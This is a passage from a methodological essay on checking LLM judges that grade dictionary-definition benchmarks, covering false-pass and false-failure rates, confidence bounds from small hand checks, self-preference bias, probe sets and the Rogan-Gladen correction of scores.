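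For 50 failures, the exact upper limit is 5.8 percent. (The two-sided Wilson interval, which splits the 5 percent between its two ends, goes up to 7.1 percent.) If 5.8 percent of the best model's 1,735 failures were right answers, the judge would have failed about 101 right answers, nearly as many as the 107 it passed. The model would then have given 208 right answers, for a true accuracy of 11.2 percent, and the judge would have failed 49 percent of them. A sample of 50 failures would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no right answers.

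Bui and colleagues conclude from their hand check that the judge's scores approximate an upper limit on the models' performance. This holds only if the false failures don't outnumber the 9 or so false passes, so no more than about 0.5 percent of the failures can be wrong. A single false failure among the 50 failures they checked would have represented about 35 in the full results and raised the estimate of true accuracy to 7.6 percent, above the reported score. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants. The study reported a sensitivity of 100 percent, but one missed case among the people checked would have lowered it to 70 percent.

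The table shows how the limits shrink with larger samples. The last column is based on the assumption that the judge was right about every answer it failed in the sample and 92 percent of those it passed.

| Verdicts checked | Highest error rate if none is wrong | Interval if 8% are wrong | Highest true accuracy of the best Mainz model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.2–18.8% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.1–15.0% | 8.5% |
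| 200 | 1.5% | 5.0–12.6% | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.4–11.6% | 6.7% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 6.1–10.4% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6.5–9.8% | 6.0% |

Checking about 560 failures and finding no errors would support the researchers' reading. If the check found one error, they would need nearly 900. If all the failures came from the best model, about 450 with no errors would be enough, because they would make up a quarter of that model's failures. Most Mainz definitions are only a few words long, so at 15 seconds per pair, a person could read 560 pairs in less than two and a half hours.

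The study's main finding would hold even if accuracy were 11 percent, because the best model still couldn't explain most Mainz words. When Bui and colleagues added 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings to the model's prompt, its score rose to 9.24 percent, and they concluded that accuracy remains below 10 percent. That conclusion is less secure, because with the same limit on false failures, accuracy could be almost 14 percent.

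### The English comparison

To show that the models could define words in general, Bui and colleagues also tested them on an English dictionary, where the models averaged 86.89 percent. The paper reports no separate hand check of these verdicts. The Mainz figures can't be used instead, because the mix of right and wrong answers is roughly reversed in English. As with the strong model in the first table, the English fail verdicts are probably much less trustworthy than the Mainz ones.

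The English scores do suggest a limit on false failures, though. The judge passed 91.69 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's English answers. Unless it passes wrong answers more readily than right ones, it passed at least that share of the right ones and so failed at most 8.3 percent of them. If its false-failure rate were equally low for Mainz, the best model's true accuracy would be at most about 6.3 percent, and the reported score would be close to an upper limit.

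This is some reason to doubt the 11 percent, but it's indirect. Models have seen many English dictionary definitions and may reproduce their wording, which makes a right answer easy for the judge to recognize. A right answer about a Mainz word is more likely to be a rough guess in different words from the dictionary's.

### Giving the judge answers of known quality

If right answers are too rare to find, someone can write them. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, tested candidate judges on 156 approved definitions and 410 definitions known to be wrong. The judges were correct 96 to 97 percent of the time.

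Even here, accuracy alone doesn't show how often the judge makes each kind of error. An accuracy of 96.5 percent means about 20 errors. If they were all approved definitions that the judge failed, its false-failure rate would be 13 percent. If they were all wrong definitions that it passed, its false-pass rate would be 5 percent.

Answers of known quality can also be easier to grade than real ones. On 150 real verdicts, the chosen judge agreed with a human grader 89.3 percent of the time on whether an answer was an exact match. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for answers of known quality, because *KoAGE* stratified the 150 verdicts by the judge's own score, which gave them a different mix from the full results. On a three-level scale, agreement was 91 percent for answers based on the word alone and 72 percent for definitions based on examples of its use. A judge validated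 on one of these kinds of prompt therefore needs to be checked again before it grades answers to the other.

For Mainz, native speakers could reword 100 of the dictionary's definitions and mix them with wrong ones. If the judge passed all 100, its false-failure rate on such answers would be 3 percent at most, which would make a rate of 49 percent on real answers hard to believe. This test would take much less work than reading 560 failures, but it wouldn't cover borderline answers like "wine" for "sour wine" unless the speakers included some.

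### A judge that fails too many right answers

The errors found in Mainz were all false passes. A study of legal questions found mostly the opposite. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, had GPT-4o answer questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and also judge the answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers graded the answers too, and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88). As shares of all the answers they checked, the results were:

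| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Graders accept** | 61.2% | 10.8% |
| **Graders reject** | 0.9% | 27.1% |

The judge and the graders agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers. The graders marked 72.0 percent right and 28.0 percent wrong. The judge failed 15 percent of the right answers (its false-failure rate), or 10.8 percent of all answers, and passed 3 percent of the wrong ones (its false-pass rate), or 0.9 percent of all answers. As a result, it scored the model at 62.1 percent, below the graders' 72.0 percent.

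The next table compares these figures with those for the best Mainz model. It shows the results first as counted by hand, then with the highest number of false failures that the hand check can't rule out.

| | Mainz, as found | Mainz, at the limit | Fire-safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 99.5% | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| False-pass rate | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| False-failure rate | 0% | 49% | 15% |
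| Pass precision | 92% | 92% | 98.6% |
| Failure precision | 100% | 94.2% | 71.5% |
| Judge's score | 6.3% | 6.3% | 62.1% |
| Corrected score | 5.8% | 11.2% | 72.0% |

The Mainz judge could reject up to about half of all right answers and still agree with people more often than the legal judge does. The legal judge is also more likely to pass a wrong answer, but its passes are more often correct, only because most of the answers it grades are right. At the legal judge's false-pass rate, the best Mainz model would have had about 56 false passes instead of 9.

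Chae and colleagues give the cells as percentages but don't give the number of answers. The 0.9 percent could be a single answer in a sample of about 110. The false-pass rate would then come from one error in about 30 wrong answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 17 percent. The false-failure rate would be more reliable, since it would come from about 12 errors in 80 right answers.

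### When the bad items are rare

High agreement is most misleading when almost everything deserves to pass. A clear recent case involves test items rather than definitions. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Tang and Qu asked whether language models can replace people in checking grammar tests. Each item is a pair of sentences with one small difference, and one sentence is labelled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, or 5.5 percent, no more than half of the people chose the labelled sentence.

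Three models from different companies then chose the more natural sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of people on 93.7 to 95.3 percent of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4 percent). But a program that accepted every label without reading the sentences would have agreed on about 94.5 percent. Of the pairs whose label people had rejected, the models caught only 9 to 20 percent, a false-pass rate of at least 80 percent, while one person caught 47 percent on average.

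These shares are rough because there were only 19 bad pairs. Catching 4 of 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 43 percent. On a larger French set with 112 bad pairs, the models caught more, 38 to 46 percent, while one person caught 50 percent. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5 raised the share of bad English pairs they caught to between 38 and 52 percent, but agreement fell to between 81 and 90 percent because they also rejected many good pairs. Choosing a method by its agreement would therefore have favored the one that missed most of the bad pairs.

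The wrong rejections also fell more often on pairs that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on the English and French pairs whose labels people supported. They were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the main validator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rejected than on those it had accepted. Deleting everything it rejected raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random, so the faulty check made the tested models look more accurate.

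*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when 14 models judged feedback on school students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with people 91 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but rejected so many valid ones that its agreement with people works out to only about 82 percent.

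In both studies, the judges had no reference and had to rely on their own knowledge of grammar or programming. A judge with a dictionary has an easier task, and the one in Mainz passed very few wrong answers. But wrong explanations of English words are probably closer to the truth than wrong guesses about dialect words, so it may pass more of them. If the judge erred at the rates that Jain and colleagues found, a model that could explain only 57 percent of the English words would score 87 percent, about the average in the Mainz study's English test. About 18 of every 50 passes would then be wrong, so reading 50 English passes would have been enough to detect errors at that rate.

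## Finding the causes of wrong verdicts

An error rate can show that a judge needs fixing, but not why it makes mistakes. Reading the wrong verdicts helps, though a single verdict often has several possible explanations. If a judge passes "mould" for *Schimmes* when the reference is "hunger", the spelling may have misled it, or it may favor answers from its own model family. It's worth first checking that the reference is sound and the match rule isn't too loose. After that, the surest way to find the cause is to change one thing, such as hiding the headword or switching to another judge, and grade the same answer again.

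### Missing and wrong details

The Mainz dictionary defines *Bitzelwasser* as carbonated mineral water. The answer "mineral water" gives the right class but leaves out the carbonation, which is the distinguishing feature. A judge can easily pass this answer because the two definitions are so close, especially since "different" in the Mainz prompt applies only to meanings that differ substantially.

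The prompt in the Chinese study is more detailed but has a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues let the judge pass an answer that covers only part of the meaning if the core is still understandable, but tell it to fail an answer that lacks a key part. A judge following these instructions could either pass or fail "mineral water".

An answer can also describe a neighbouring thing, such as lemonade. The best recent evidence on such answers comes from factual questions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct reference and a wrong answer based on a plausible alternative that GPT-5 had suggested. For example, the reference was that Iceland is made up of volcanoes, and the wrong answer had glaciers instead. On science questions, Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the Mainz judge, passed 16 percent of these plausible wrong answers but only 8 percent of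 wrong answers picked at random. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 54 percent of the plausible ones, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 passed about 1 percent.

This is another reason to doubt that the Mainz judge's very low false-pass rate on dialect words would hold for ordinary words, where wrong definitions are more likely to resemble the glacier examples.

An LLM judge should handle opposites better than the similarity scores that fail to separate *hot* from *cold*, because the judge can take account of a word like "without". But the dictionary studies don't report separate error rates for opposites, so this needs testing for each judge.

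A correct answer with a wrong addition is harder to catch. A judge that only checks for the reference's content will find all of it in "carbonated mineral water with lemon juice". The judge also has to check whether anything in the answer conflicts with the reference.

To see which of these problems a judge has, a researcher can label each false pass as too broad, too narrow, a neighbour, an opposite or a wrong addition. If most are too broad, the prompt can ask two questions instead of one: does everything the reference describes fit the answer, and does everything the answer describes fit the reference? All *Bitzelwasser* is mineral water, but some mineral water isn't fizzy, so "mineral water" gets a yes to the first question and a no to the second, which means it is too broad. If the judge says yes to both, the definitions match. This applies the idea behind the precision and recall scores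 of Ide and colleagues to the details within a single sense.

The two questions work well for things, less well for actions, and hardly at all for interjections like *gosh*. They can also make the judge too strict about details that don't matter, such as the Japanese origin of *hajimi*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a finding that LLMs grading essays penalize minor errors that people discount. Someone could mark the essential features of each reference in advance, but for the Mainz test that would mean reading 1,851 entries.

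### When the judge overrides the reference

Some of what a judge learned about words and facts in training will contradict the reference, but the judge is instructed to grade against the reference anyway. To test whether judges do this, Lee and colleagues gave them wrong references.

They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (mostly questions about who did something) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA (which includes questions about facts that change over time). They replaced the correct references in two ways. A *random swap* uses another answer of the same type from the same question set, such as another person's name. A *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer from GPT-5. The researchers kept only plausible swaps that none of their 13 judges marked as correct.

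GPT-4o then wrote one sentence to match the original reference and another to match the swapped one. Each judge graded both sentences against both references, giving four verdicts per question. The judge should pass a sentence if it matches the reference provided and fail it otherwise, whether or not that reference is correct.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan and the random swap is Bing Russell. With the swapped reference, the sentence "Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book is Bing Russell" should be marked correct. GPT-4o marked it wrong, explaining that the correct answer should be Shere Khan.

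With random swaps, all 13 judges lost accuracy on all four question sets. The losses were largest on SciQ. The table shows five of the judges on that set.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Fails answers that match the swapped reference | Passes true answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86% | 15% |
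| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1% | 8% |

A judge that failed every answer would be right half the time, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would almost never be right. GPT-4o came close to failing every answer, since it usually failed those that either the reference or its own knowledge contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to relying only on its own knowledge, since it also passed most of the true answers that the reference ruled out.

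Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 77.1 percent, and Llama's from 92.0 to 78.8 percent. Accuracy also fell less on PopQA, perhaps because almost any name is a conceivable answer to a "who" question.

The researchers' other experiments support the explanation that the judges relied on knowledge from training. The loss almost disappeared when the swapped reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, so the judges could follow references that matched their own answers. The loss was larger when the researchers swapped in a famous person rather than an obscure one, and when the reference contradicted a fact that never changes rather than one that changes quickly.

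Larger models weren't consistently better. Versions that reason before replying usually did better, but reasoning raised the smaller Qwen3 4B's score only from 54.7 to 58.3 percent on SciQ with random swaps. Its reasoning version passed nearly all the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also 76 percent of the true answers that contradicted that reference.

#### Why changing the prompt helped little

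Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. On SciQ, the accuracy lost to swapping changed as follows:

| Prompt | Points lost, random swap | Points lost, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
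| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped most with random swaps but still left a loss of 34 points. Asking for reasoning improved verdicts on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had explicitly set the reference aside and relied on its training instead. Written reasons can therefore make this error more common, but they also make it easy to spot.

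GPT-5's results suggest that the problem shrinks with better models, but newer models may still have it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models a passage and told them to answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's prior knowledge than when the two agreed. This task differs from comparing two short texts, so the figure doesn't predict how often GPT-5.2 would override a dictionary.

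#### Which words are at risk

These experiments used factual questions, often with absurd references, rather than dictionary entries, but they suggest which words to check first. Familiar-looking words with unfamiliar meanings are riskier than completely new words, which should be fairly safe because the judge has little knowledge that could contradict the dictionary.

Dialects have many such words. The Bavarian *dawischn*, for example, means "to catch" but looks like the Standard German *dazwischen* ("in between"). New senses of old words cause the same problem. Zheng and colleagues tested models on a collection of recent English words, in which *ice* refers to petrol and diesel cars that take up charging spots for electric ones. They found that models tend to define words like this by their most common meaning. A judge with the same tendency might pass "frozen water" and fail the correct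 definition.

The clearest sign of a wrong verdict is that the judge failed an answer that nearly repeats the reference. A program can find these cases by sorting the failed answers by how many words they share with the reference, and a crude overlap score is good enough for this. The opposite error is passing an answer that gives a word's ordinary meaning when the dictionary gives a different one.

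The simplest remedy is to hide the headword from the judge. Lee and colleagues' judges always saw the question, from which they could infer what the right answer ought to be, and a judge can do the same from a visible headword. For puns and other entries where the headword has to stay, it is better to use a reasoning model, instruct it directly to follow the dictionary, and then test it with swapped references.

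### Length and style

Judge models often prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each correct definition from a model was better or worse than the human-written reference, and it preferred the longer definition in 81.07 percent of cases. The references averaged 19 words, and many of the models wrote longer definitions.

Length may not be the whole reason, because a longer definition can also contain more useful information. When GPT-4 compared correct definitions of words for new concepts with the human references, it preferred 94 percent of GPT-3.5's definitions but only 58 percent of those by the much smaller OLMo 7B Instruct. GPT-3.5 may have written better definitions, or GPT-4 may have favored a model from its own family, but the comparison can't show which.

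In the Polish study by Tomaszewska and colleagues, GPT-4o compared human definitions with those of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. It preferred Llama's definition for 57 percent of the words and DeepSeek's for 60 percent. All three human annotators, comparing blind, preferred the models' definitions less often. A bias toward its own model family can't explain GPT-4o's preference, because both models come from other families. GPT-4o may have favored a style that many language models share.

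These preferences have less effect on pass-or-fail verdicts. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge has to pick a winner, so when both definitions are correct, it can only decide by style, detail or length. In a pass-or-fail test, the answer only has to match the reference in meaning, so it can pass even if it is less well written. GPT-4o's pass-or-fail verdicts on the same Polish definitions were within the range of the annotators' own.

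Length can still affect a verdict because each extra statement may match the reference or be wrong. A rambling answer may pass under a lenient rule because one part happens to fit, or fail under a strict rule because of a single mistake.

To check whether an answer's length causes wrong verdicts, a researcher can compare the false-pass and false-failure rates of short and long answers. But long answers may come mostly from certain models or be about harder words, so a difference wouldn't prove that length is the cause. A better test is to cut the unnecessary words from some answers and grade them again. If the meaning is the same but the verdict changes, the wording caused the change.

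The simplest way to prevent this is to ask all the tested models for one short definition, as in the Mainz study, but models don't always comply. Zheng and colleagues gave their models examples of short answers, and the models trained to follow instructions still wrote long ones. A hard word limit would keep answers short but could cut off a necessary detail, since some words take longer to explain.

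### Judges that grade their own answers

Llama 3.3 70B was the judge in the Mainz study and also scored highest of the 12 tested models. It may have favored its own answers, but a strong model is a natural choice of judge and likely to score well.

Two other results from the study make self-preference a less likely explanation for Llama 3.3 70B's lead, though they don't rule out a small bias. Bui and colleagues also had the models produce the Mainz word for a given meaning and scored the answers by exact matching, without a judge. Llama still came second out of 12. On a separate set of 250 words, which Llama did judge, Phi-4 came first with 9.6 percent and Llama second with 8.8 percent.

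Llama's lead in the main test is also small, with 116 passes to 102 for second-place Gemma 3 27B. The hand check suggests that about 9 of Llama's passes, or 8 percent, were false. If another 14, the size of its lead, were also false, the share would rise to about 20 percent. Someone could check whether false passes explain the lead by reading both models' 218 passes without knowing which model wrote each answer. In the English test, Llama led GPT-OSS 120B by only half a percentage point, so even a slight bias could have changed the order.

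#### How common self-preference is

Pass-or-fail judges do favor their own answers in some tasks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges that were also among the tested models. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own answers by its average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated families:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on its own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

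A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The formula needs the comparison with other models so that a judge equally lenient to all models also gets 1.

The first test used instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, but only two judges had ratios clearly above 1. In the second test, the judges decided whether computer programs would pass a set of tests, and most judges favored themselves. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, even though 97 percent of its verdicts were right. A ratio can be very high when the judge rarely passes anyone else's wrong answers, so it has to be read together with the false-pass rates.

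The third test, of medical advice, is closer to grading definitions because the verdicts need some interpretation. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. But the two Llama 4 models had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, so they graded their own answers more strictly than those of other models. These ratios are less certain because they were measured against the majority vote of five judge models rather than of people. Llama 3.3 70B wasn't in the study, and the mixed results for its successors give no strong reason to expect a bias in either direction.

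Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in side-by-side comparisons than in pass-or-fail grading. They also found that telling a model to reason more didn't reduce self-preference in the first test.

A judge may also pass its own answers simply because it has learned the wrong meaning of a word. A model that has wrongly learned that *Schimmes* means "mould" will give that answer when tested and may accept it when grading. Hiding the headword should help with this as well.

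#### Using another judge

To avoid self-preference, researchers can use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. If every strong family is in the test, they can grade the answers with several judges and see whether the results change. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, compared the scores from its panel of judges with those from each judge alone. The differences between the tested models stayed about the same, which suggests that self-preference hadn't distorted the comparison much.

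A judge from another family can be stricter with every model, so a drop in one model's score after the switch isn't evidence of bias. If a model loses more than the others when it stops grading itself, that suggests self-preference but doesn't prove it. To measure self-preference directly, people have to identify wrong answers by the judge's model and by other models, then compare the share of each that the judge passed.

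A panel of judges can help too. In Pombal and colleagues' first test, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so five strong judges may provide much less than five independent opinions.

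### Weak language skills

A judge can also fail because it doesn't understand the language well enough. In *Make Every Letter Count*, Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on Bavarian. They paired each of 10,000 Standard German words with the ten Bavarian words closest to it in spelling. Native speakers labelled the Bavarian word in each of the 100,000 pairs as a direct translation of the German one, an inflected form of a translation, or neither. For example, *Zwaasprochig* is a translation of *zweisprachig* ("bilingual"), but the similar-looking *dreisprochige* means "trilingual".

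The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the three results, so that the rare labels count as much as the common one. A perfect score is 1. The best model, Mistral 123B, scored 0.567, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.428. Labelling every pair "neither" would score 0.300, and a simple statistical model that used only spelling scored 0.364. The native speakers agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.86), so the task was much easier for them.

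The models had particular trouble telling translations from inflected forms. That distinction usually doesn't matter in a dictionary test. But a judge shown a dialect word may misread it and grade the answer against the wrong meaning.

Sentences showing how the dialect word is used helped the models translate it but made them worse at judging pairs, so an example sentence isn't a safe remedy. Prompts in German also gave worse results than prompts in English. (The researchers had chosen the best of 22 English prompts for each model and then translated it, which gave English an advantage.)

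The Mainz judge avoids most of this problem because it compares two texts in Standard German. The problem returns if an answer or a reference contains dialect or obsolete words, like *Schelbeere* in the 1732 Estonian dictionary. A judge that doesn't recognize such a word is practically grading without a reference.

Judges tend to be lenient when they have no reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models graded answers to exam questions, mathematics problems and writing tasks without a reference. On average, the share of answers each model marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. An unclear reference could therefore lead to false passes, although a cautious judge might fail everything it can't interpret.

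Researchers can find these errors by comparing the judge's error rates for entries with and without dialect or old-fashioned wording. The best remedy is to rewrite the reference in modern standard language before grading and have someone who knows the older word check the rewrite.

### The same wrong verdict every time

Researchers sometimes run a judge several times to see whether its verdicts are stable, but stable verdicts can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Each judge scored each response three times from 0 to 100, and nine people also scored the responses.

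Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 percent. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreement among the human graders doesn't explain this, since the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. Both models scored the responses too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10.

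These judges were far weaker than current ones and had no reference to compare with, so we can infer little from the correlations about a good dictionary judge. But any judge can repeat a mistake, because a model tends to give the same verdict when it gets the same text. Its verdicts will almost certainly be identical if the researcher sets it to always choose its most likely next word.

A majority vote over repeated runs may not help. Voting removes many random errors, as it does with human graders, but if a judge always misjudges the same 10 percent of answers, the majority will still be wrong on those answers.

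Repeated runs reveal the answers on which the judge's verdict varies, and people can then grade those answers. Finding mistakes the judge repeats on every run requires changing something about the task, such as the order of the two definitions or the wording of the answer. If the verdict changes when the meaning hasn't, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. The judge may also be wrong in every version, so some of its verdicts need to be compared with verdicts known to be correct.

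### Building a probe set from the dictionary

A *probe set* is a collection of artificial answers whose correct verdicts are known. Researchers can build one by making a single deliberate change to each of several dictionary definitions, either keeping or altering its meaning. The single change makes a wrong verdict easier to explain than one on a real answer.

The table shows probes for *Bitzelwasser*. The verdicts follow the rule that an explanation must include the distinguishing feature and contain no clear errors. "Mineral water" could pass under a looser rule, so researchers need to set the rule before they write the probes.

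| Probe | Reference | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | carbonated mineral water | sparkling water from a mineral spring | pass |
| Broader term | carbonated mineral water | mineral water | fail |
| Neighbour's definition | carbonated mineral water | sour wine | fail |
| Opposite | carbonated mineral water | still mineral water | fail |
| Wrong addition | carbonated mineral water | carbonated mineral water with lemon juice | fail |
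| Padded right answer | carbonated mineral water | a drink that people may have on many occasions, namely sparkling water from a mineral spring | pass |
| Padded wrong answer | carbonated mineral water | a drink that people may have on many occasions, namely still mineral water | fail |
| Swapped reference, matching answer | hunger | a strong need to eat | pass |
| Swapped reference, original meaning | hunger | carbonated mineral water | fail |

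"Sour wine" is the definition of *Rachebutzer*, another drink in the same dictionary. A word closer in meaning would make a harder test. Embeddings can help find one, but someone still has to check that it isn't a synonym.

The results are most informative when compared in pairs. If the judge passes the paraphrase but fails the padded version, the extra words are the likely cause. If it passes "mineral water" but fails "still mineral water", it detects a contradiction but not an omission. If it passes both, it is probably checking little more than the general category.

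The swapped references need two runs, one with the headword shown and one with it hidden. *Bitzelwasser* suits this test because its ending, *Wasser*, suggests some kind of water. If the judge accepts "a strong need to eat" only when the headword is hidden, it is relying on what the headword suggests instead of the reference. Common words from the English dictionary would be an even stronger test, because the judge can already define them accurately.

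The set can also test for self-preference. The judge's own model and a model from another family each write paraphrases and wrong answers for the same entries, and native speakers check them without knowing which model wrote each one. A judge without self-preference should make about as many errors on one model's answers as on the other's. It's better not to have the judge's model write the whole set, because the judge might recognize its own wording unusually easily.

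With 100 entries, the nine probes in the table make 900 comparisons, which is few next to the 22,000 answers the judge already has to grade. If the judge made no errors on 100 probes of one type, the rule of three would put its error rate on that type at 3 percent or less. But not every entry suits every probe. *Hunger* has no obvious distinguishing feature to remove, and many words have no opposite.

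Researchers should report results by type, because an overall percentage would depend on how many probes of each type they happened to write. A high error rate on one type doesn't show how much those errors affect the real score. If the judge passes 30 percent of overly broad definitions but the tested models rarely write them, correcting another weakness may matter more. The labels on real false passes show which types are common.

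Some of the material for probes already exists in sense-alignment datasets, in which lexicographers and computational linguists pair definitions of the same word from two dictionaries and label each pair as exact, broader, narrower or related. A judge should pass the exact pairs and fail those that are only related. Broader and narrower pairs are the most useful for testing whether a judge notices a missing detail, as long as the match rule states which of them should pass. But because lexicographers wrote them, the definitions don't contain the padding and confident mistakes that language models add, so researchers still have to write probes with these flaws.

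## Correcting the scores and deciding whether to rely on the judge

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can use a little algebra to turn the score it gives into an estimate of the tested model's true accuracy. This removes the effect of wrong verdicts on the total, but it doesn't identify those verdicts or fix a faulty answer key.

### How true accuracy becomes a score

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are truly right, $m$ the judge's false-failure rate and $f$ its false-pass rate. The judge passes a share $1-m$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall pass rate is

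$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The table shows the scores from a judge that fails 5 percent of right answers and passes 3 percent of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Points from right answers | Points from wrong answers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.85 | 7.6% |
| 37.5% | 35.6 | 1.9 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 57.0 | 1.2 | 58.2% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 0.3 | 85.8% |

The same judge scores the weak model too high and the strong one too low. The weak model produces many wrong answers that the judge can pass by mistake and few right ones that it can fail, while the strong model produces mostly right answers.

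The two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy is $f/(m+f)$, here 37.5 percent. Models below that point score too high, and models above it score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a much more lenient judge, with $f$ at 30 percent and $m$ at 10 percent. Its errors cancel at 75 percent, so it scores all but very good models too high.

### Solving for the true accuracy

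Rearranging the equation gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting $f$ removes the passes that the judge would give even if every answer were wrong. Dividing by $1-m-f$ rescales the result so that a model with every answer right scores 100 percent. For the weak model in the table, (7.6 − 3)/92 gives 5 percent again.

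The division also magnifies any error in the estimates. The effect is small with a denominator of 0.92, but if $m$ and $f$ were both 30 percent, the denominator would be 0.4 and every error would be multiplied by 2.5. If a judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, the denominator is zero and its score contains no information about accuracy.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM that judged whether two points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. In a hand-labelled sample, the LLM correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so $m$ was 12.9 percent and $f$ was 3.2 percent. If the LLM labels fewer than 3.2 percent of the pairs similar, the formula gives a negative share, which the researchers replace with zero.

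Impossible results like this can come from a small sample or from a formula that doesn't fit the data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one class in a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100 percent, and for 28 of them the entire confidence interval was too. Sampling error alone would rarely do that, so a poor fit is the more likely cause there. If a corrected dictionary score is impossible but its interval includes possible values, more hand grading may fix it. If the whole interval is impossible, the judge's error rates were probably measured on answers unlike those in the test.

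### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Suppose the judge in the table grades 1,851 answers from the strong model and passes 85.8 percent. The usual confidence interval runs from 84.2 to 87.4 percent, which excludes the true rate of 90 percent. Testing more words would narrow the interval but not move it toward 90 percent.

A correct interval also has to include the uncertainty in $m$ and $f$. If people have graded $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, and the judge has graded $n$ answers in the test, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

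$$V = \frac{1}{(1-m-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,m(1-m)}{n_R} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_W}\right]$$

and the 95 percent interval is about $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{V}$. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The other two shrink only when people grade more.

For a weak model, $(1-p)^2$ is large, so the interval depends mostly on how well the researchers know the false-pass rate. For a strong model, it depends mostly on the false-failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the most efficient mix of hand-graded answers, which is approximately

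$$\frac{n_W}{n_R} = \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{m}}$$

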